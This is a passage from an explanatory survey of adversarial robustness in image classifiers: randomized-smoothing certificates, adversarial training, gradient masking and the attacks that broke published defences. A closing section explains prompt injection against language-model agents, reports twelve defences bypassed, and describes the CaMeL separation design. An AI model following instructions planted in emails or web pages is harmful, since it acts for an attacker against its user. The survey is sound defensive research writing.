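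At most radii, Sun and colleagues' method beat the best earlier method that adapts the noise to the image. At radii of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.25, however, a fixed noise level of 0.5 did better, even though they had fine-tuned their own classifier but not the one used with fixed noise. Choosing the noise level for each image lets one system certify some images at large radii while losing less accuracy on unaltered images than a fixed level of 1.0 does.

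On ImageNet too, a fixed level of 0.5 gave the higher figures up to a radius of 1.5:

| Method | Unaltered | ℓ2 radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed noise of 0.5 with a diffusion model | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Noise chosen for each image | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

The fixed noise level certifies 15 percentage points more images than Cohen and colleagues did at radii of 0.5 and 1.0. A lower noise level might certify even more at radius 0.5, since they found that a level of 0.25 worked best there.

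Several papers from 2026 report better results than the methods they chose to compare against, so their claims do not establish a single ranking. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 44.3% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.75, higher than any entry in that column of the first table. On ImageNet, its 32.7% at a radius of 1.5 is slightly below the 34.8% for fixed noise. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 than the methods in a 2023 benchmark. On ImageNet it trails the methods that use diffusion models, but runs 9 to 12 times faster. The highest ImageNet figures among all these results are still 64.4% at a radius of 0.5 and 52.4% at 1.0.

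Certified accuracy is far lower at the distance most attacks use. An ℓ∞ change of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 can have an ℓ2 length of 1.74, and the per-image method certifies only 8.8% of images at 1.75. Bartoldson and colleagues' record network was 73.71% accurate under AutoAttack at 8/255. The two figures come from different networks, and the certificate must also cover many changes that the ℓ∞ attacker is not allowed to make, such as switching three colour values from minimum to maximum. Even so, for most of the images that withstand attack at this distance, smoothing does not prove that a better attack would fail.

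### Certificates that turned out to be false

A defender who puts the wrong number into a correct theorem can get a false guarantee. Some systems discard noisy copies on which the network is unsure and count votes only among the rest. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar showed in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (September 2026) that the usual formula can then give a false certificate.

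Suppose the system discards nine copies out of ten and one label gets nine tenths of the remaining votes. The formula would take $p_A$ to be 0.9, but only 9% of all copies were both kept and given that label. The proof applies to the 9%, not to the share among the copies kept, because the number kept also changes when an attacker alters the image.

A one-dimensional case shows the error. Suppose the noise has standard deviation 1 and the system keeps only noisy values below −1, which it labels A, and above 1, which it labels B. For an input of −0.1, 57.6% of the kept values are labelled A, so the formula gives a radius of 0.19, but the system's answer changes at 0, which is 0.1 away.

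Khilji and colleagues then examined published code that keeps a noisy copy only if the network's confidence in it exceeds 0.9. On CIFAR-10, the faulty calculation gave a certified accuracy of 60.1% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. A valid calculation for the same classifier, which counts the discarded copies in the total, gave 32.0%. Ordinary smoothing without a filter gave 39.2%, so the filter lowered the classifier's true certified accuracy while raising the reported figure. In a sample of 128 images chosen without looking at the model's output, the researchers confirmed 12 cases in which the classifier's answer changed within the supposedly safe radius.

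Discarding copies leaves the formula correct if the kept region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The kept region in the example is not convex, because it consists of two separate parts.

### Hiding a record and recognising an object

Like differential privacy, these certificates hold against attackers with unlimited computing power, even those who know every weight and the distribution of the noise. Certificates that rely on sampling hold only if the attacker does not control the random numbers. Lecuyer and colleagues warn that someone who submits the same altered image many times has more chances of getting an unlucky sample.

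Both kinds of guarantee also reduce accuracy, but a database can usually tolerate more noise than a classifier can. The curator of a large survey can hide one person's answer and still publish a useful total. An ℓ∞ attacker may change all 3,072 pixel values in an image at once, which is like changing every record in a database. Hiding arbitrary changes to every record would make any database useless, so a classifier can be protected only if the change to each pixel value is small.

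The classifier must also preserve the evidence that separates classes, which may be slight. The handwritten 4 and 9 in Goodfellow's comparison were 2.83 apart in ℓ2. No classifier that labels both correctly can have certificates larger than 1.42 for both, because the image halfway between them would need two labels. The limit would be lower for data with closer classes, whatever the defence. Differential privacy has no such limit, because the curator never has to distinguish two databases that differ in only one person.

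A certificate also guarantees only that an answer is stable, and even a classifier that gives every image the same label is stable. Certified accuracy excludes wrong answers, but calculating it requires test images with known labels. Lecuyer and colleagues kept only the CIFAR-10 predictions with a certified radius of at least 0.05, which covered over 60% of the images. Of those predictions, 93.9% were right and the other 6.1% were wrong despite being certified as stable.

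In use, the classifier certifies the image it receives, which an attacker may already have altered. If the original had a certified radius of 0.5, an attacker who changes it by a distance of 2 may reach a region where the classifier confidently gives another answer, and the altered image can then receive a valid certificate. Lecuyer and colleagues suggest acting only on certified predictions and leaving the rest to a person. That catches images close to a boundary between classes, but not ones that the attacker has pushed well past it.

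## The record of attacks on published defences

Most published defences come without certificates. Their designers attack the defended model themselves and report the share of images it still classifies correctly. Other researchers have often lowered this figure with better attacks, sometimes to zero. Adversarial training has held up much better than other defences.

### Training against an attacker

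Goodfellow and his co-authors trained a digit classifier on adversarial examples in 2014, using an attack that takes a single step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defender's task as one optimisation problem. If θ stands for the network's weights, *L* for its loss and *S* for the set of allowed changes, the defender looks for

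$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the most damaging change to one image, and the outer minimum is the defender's problem of finding weights that do well despite that change.

The best weights for a classifier depend on whether an attacker can change its input. Suppose a classifier can either add up 100 faint pixels, each adding 0.02 towards the right class, or use one strong pixel that adds 1. Without an attacker, the faint pixels give the larger total, 2 against 1. An attacker who can change every pixel by 0.03 lowers the first total by 3, to −1, so the classifier gets the answer wrong, but lowers the second only to 0.97. Ordinary training would favour the faint pixels and adversarial training the strong one.

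Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent. This attack starts at a random point in the perturbation set and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that increases the loss, moving back to the nearest allowed point whenever a step leaves the set. During training, the defender attacks each batch of images this way and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images. With the usual ten steps, each round of training on CIFAR-10 takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, according to Bartoldson and colleagues.

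The attack may miss a more damaging change. To see how likely this was, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual images. The runs ended at widely separated points, but all reached nearly the same loss. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no gradient-based attack would find a much more damaging change.

They compared this limited attacker with the polynomially bounded adversary of cryptography. The comparison favours the defence, because a real attacker can use methods that need no gradients.

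"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" (2017) presented a network for CIFAR-10 that was 46% accurate under attack at its best, and invited others to break it. RobustBench, a public ranking of defended image classifiers, now lists the network's accuracy under attack as 44.04%. Years of better attacks have lowered the measured figure by only about two percentage points.

### Hiding the gradient

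Gradient-based attacks use information about how a slight change to each pixel would affect the loss. A defence can remove that information without eliminating the adversarial examples. This is called gradient masking, and it makes a weak defence look strong in tests that use standard attacks.

Goodfellow and three co-authors presented thermometer encoding in 2018 to break the linear behaviour that Goodfellow had blamed for adversarial examples. A ten-level version replaces each pixel value with ten digits, with a 1 for each tenth that the value exceeds, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the value to 0.69 changes no digits, but raising it to 0.71 flips the seventh to 1. The encoding's slope is zero almost everywhere, so ordinary gradient descent has no direction to follow, even if the image at 0.71 fools the network.

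Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, got around this by running each image through the real encoding to get the network's answer, but calculating the gradient as if the encoding's steps were a smooth ramp. The resulting directions were slightly wrong but good enough for the attack to work over many iterations.

Athalye and colleagues used this and related attacks on defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. They selected the papers that claimed robustness against an attacker who knows the whole network and the defence, but not the random numbers drawn for each answer. They excluded two papers with proofs and one that claimed protection only against attackers who cannot see the model. Seven of the remaining nine defences masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partly,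 within the limits that each defence's designers had set.

For some of these defences, the table compares the accuracy under attack that the designers reported with the accuracy under the new attacks, which changed each pixel value by at most about 8/255.

| Defence | What it does | Reported | Under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each value into a row of digits | 50% | 0% |
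| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Also trains on attacked images | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | Rescales each image at random before classifying it | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Replaces each image with a nearby, more probable one | 46% | 9% |

The 30% accuracy is lower than adversarial training achieves without the encoding. The designers had trained their network against an attack that the encoding weakened, so the network never learned to withstand a strong one.

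The random resizing defence relied on attackers not knowing the random numbers drawn for each image. Its designers had considered it computationally impossible to attack a larger set of random choices. Athalye and colleagues simulated the random choices and used the average gradient across them to construct the attack. The classifier's accuracy fell to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten of ten trials.

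Athalye and colleagues only partly broke Defense-GAN, which replaces each handwritten digit with the closest one that an image generator can produce. They found adversarial examples among the generator's own images, which a perfect version of the defence would have left unchanged. The real version sometimes altered them, which undermined the attack. A different attack succeeded 45% of the time.

The two defences that did not mask gradients both used forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not push their accuracy under attack below what had been claimed. They measured 47% accuracy for Mądry and colleagues' method. The other defence had claimed only 16%, against changes half as large.

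They also listed signs that a defence is masking gradients. One sign is that an attacker who sees the weights does worse than one who does not. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training showed this sign in its designers' own results, where it was 80% accurate against their attack with full knowledge but only 67% accurate on adversarial examples computed for another network. Another sign is that an attack sometimes fails even with no limit on how much it can change the image, since such an attack could replace the whole picture and should always succeed.

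Masking slows an attack, but Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence is no more robust if finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds instead of one. With encryption, a longer key increases the computation an attacker needs. No masking defence in their study came with an argument that the attacker's computation would grow in this way.

### Thirteen more defences

After 2018, designers tested their defences more carefully. The share of papers that included an adaptive attack, one designed for the defence being tested, rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) asked whether this testing meant that the newer defences were sound.

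"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" tested thirteen defences from three leading conferences. The researchers chose defences that each illustrated a distinct idea, and took only one where two seemed likely to fail for the same reason. They reported on every defence they chose, whatever the result. All thirteen were much less accurate under attack than their designers had reported, and most were no more robust than a baseline model. Every team that replied accepted that the attacks worked.

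One of the thirteen defences, *k*-winners-take-all, is designed to mask gradients. After each layer of the network, it keeps the *k* largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values are kept, so the output changes abruptly and its gradient at one point is a poor guide to its value nearby. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the accuracy of one such network, which was also adversarially trained, to 0.16%.

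Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break any of the thirteen defences. Their attacks were simpler than the ones the designers had tried, and usually consisted of gradient descent on a better-chosen loss. Many designers had tested their defence with an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier one, but hadn't adapted the attack to their own. No single attack would have worked on all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate this kind of test.

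The result is strong evidence that researchers evaluated defences badly, but weaker evidence that defence is hopeless. Even if the thirteen had been a random sample, the failure of all of them would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to a fifth of similar defences being sound. They weren't a random sample, and published defences are a small part of those that could exist. Tramèr and colleagues deny that the underlying techniques are worthless, since some version of them may yet improve robustness.

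The record does establish that these defences failed, and that a designer's own failure to break a defence is poor evidence that it is robust. No number of failed attacks can prove robustness, because a single later success would refute the claim.

### Robust accuracy on the standard benchmarks

RobustBench was set up to separate real progress from overestimates in a field with more than 3,000 papers. It runs AutoAttack on every model. It also accepts results from adaptive attacks and ranks models by the lowest accuracy anyone has found.

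In April 2026, the highest robust accuracy listed on RobustBench for CIFAR-10, at an attack size of 8/255, was still the 73.71% that Bartoldson and colleagues reached in 2024. An ordinary network on the same list classifies 94.78% of unaltered images correctly and 0.0% under attack. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, the best figure for the same attack size is 42.66%. RobustBench has no CIFAR-10 entries from after 2024, so it may be missing newer work.

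For ImageNet, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, reported 71.0% accuracy under attack at 4/255, half the attack size used on CIFAR-10. The previous record was 11.4 points lower. They trained a network with a billion parameters on more than a billion captioned images from the web. To reduce the computation, they used small images and a one-step attack for most of the training, then finished with full-sized images and three steps. The network was trained only against ℓ∞ changes, but its robustness extended to ℓ2 changes, where it beat earlier ℓ∞-trained networks by about 14 points.

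Some sources give figures above 73.71% for CIFAR-10. *VanillaBench* names a network with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack as the most robust of all. That network uses *MeanSparse* (2024), which adds a step to an already trained network to suppress small variations of its internal values around their average. When researchers replaced the added step with a smooth approximation while calculating gradients, a technique Athalye and colleagues had used in 2018, the apparent gain disappeared.

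| Network | Without MeanSparse | With it, under AutoAttack | With it, under the adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, record of 2024 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, record of 2023 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, record of 2023 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases, the addition made the network look more robust but actually made it slightly less robust. The errors are far smaller than those of 2018. No adaptive attack has lowered the AutoAttack figure for any of the fifteen highest CIFAR-10 entries by more than 3.14 points. Nearly all of these entries were adversarially trained, so measurement has become fairly dependable for networks of this kind. The sixteenth entry has a more unusual design, based on differential equations, and adversarial examples computed for another network reduced its figure from 71.28% to 64.20%.

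Robust networks are still less accurate on unaltered images. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks average 93.65% accuracy on them, whereas *VanillaBench* gives 99.5% for the best ordinary network. The robust networks therefore make about 13 times as many errors, although part of the difference comes from the design of the networks.

### The distance from a cipher

David Evans, a security researcher at the University of Virginia, compared the standards of different fields in a 2018 talk. Evans (2018), in *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?*, put the attacker's chance of success in cryptography, in the security of computer systems and in machine learning side by side. Carlini, in *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, credits Evans with the comparison and gives it in this form:

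| Field | Attack success that a good defence allows | Success at which it counts as broken |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 2⁻¹²⁸ | 2⁻¹²⁷ |
| Computer systems | 2⁻³² | 2⁻²⁰ |
| Machine learning | 2⁻¹ | 2⁰ |

"Broken" describes a much smaller failure in cryptography than in work on adversarial examples. A cipher meant to limit an attacker's chance of success to 2⁻¹²⁸ is considered broken if someone doubles that chance, even though it remains negligible. A defended classifier already fails about half the time under attack, and people call it broken when it fails every time.

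On this scale, the record on CIFAR-10 has improved by about one bit. Under attack, Mądry and colleagues' network fails on 55.96% of images, or 2⁻⁰·⁸, and the 2024 network fails on 26.29%, or 2⁻¹·⁹. An attacker who can try three independent images against the 2024 network has about a 60% chance that at least one has a known adversarial example.

The two figures are not directly comparable, however. The cipher's figure is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and it rises with more attempts. The classifier's is the share of images that an attack can alter successfully, and repeating the same attack on a robust image achieves nothing. Some of the 26.29% are errors that the network makes without any attack, or altered pictures that people no longer recognise. The comparison therefore overstates the gap, but correcting for these differences would not bring a classifier anywhere near 2⁻¹²⁸.

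Carlini uses the comparison to suggest that the field may be "crypto pre-Shannon" rather than like cryptography in the 1990s. Before Shannon defined secrecy exactly, a cipher was secure only in the sense that nobody had yet read the messages. Carlini's other reason concerns distance, which he illustrates with alterations of one image that have the same ℓ2 size. If equal distances can look very different to a person, a proof about distance does not yet define what the defender wants. A later version of the talk, *Adversarially (non-)Robust Machine Learning*, adds that classifiers also fail when data change naturally.

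In *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, a talk from around 2022, Carlini compares the field's progress with that of symmetric-key cryptography. Cryptographers took less than six years to arrive at AES, which he calls "basically perfect". After more than six years of work on adversarial examples, researchers were still publishing defences that undergraduates could break. He does see some progress. He thinks researchers have become good at evaluating defences when they try hard, and the result that surprised him most was certified robustness on ImageNet.

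The contrast leaves out an advantage that the designers of AES had. They could choose the problem that attackers had to solve, which someone defending an image classifier cannot do.

Schneier was more hopeful in *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (2020). He wrote that machine learning is easy to attack and that new defences are broken soon after publication, but that the same was true of cryptography in the 1990s, before the science eventually settled down. But he thought the comparison was limited, calling machine learning a "sloppy misunderstood mess" with nothing like the mathematical soundness of cryptography.

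Developments since then partly support each of them. For image classifiers, careful evaluations of defences now usually hold up against later attacks. But the robustness they measure has levelled off below what any cryptographer would accept.

### Language models

Attacks on language models do not even have an agreed perturbation set, because an attacker can write any text. In prompt injection, a common attack, the attacker places instructions in text the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as if they came from its user.

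Recent defences have been broken as earlier ones were. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that they had bypassed twelve recent defences, most of them with attack success rates above 90%. The original evaluations had found rates near zero for most of the twelve.

More computation at answer time can help the defender. Zaremba and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested two OpenAI models that reason before they answer. They gave the models no adversarial training and only let them reason for longer. Against many attacks, the success rate fell towards zero as the models used more computation. As in the *T*² rule of thumb, the defender gains safety by using more computing power. But there were important exceptions, including requests where the right response was unclear, which extra reasoning does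 not settle.

In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, is unlikely ever to be fully solved. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in the same month that it may never be possible to eliminate the problem. It contrasted prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which a website runs a visitor's text as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by keeping commands and data strictly apart, but a language model receives both as one stream of text.

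*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, a design that restores some of that separation outside the model. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program of the steps to take. Another reads the untrusted text but has no tools and can only return values, such as a date or an address. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each value came from and blocks actions that a security policy forbids. A malicious email can still supply a false date, but it cannot add a step that forwards the user's files.

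On AgentDojo, a collection of simulated tasks such as managing email and bank payments, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with this guarantee, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The guarantee doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack, so a cleverer prompt doesn't defeat it. It covers what the system does but not what it tells its user, so an attacker can still cause it to give a misleading summary of an email.
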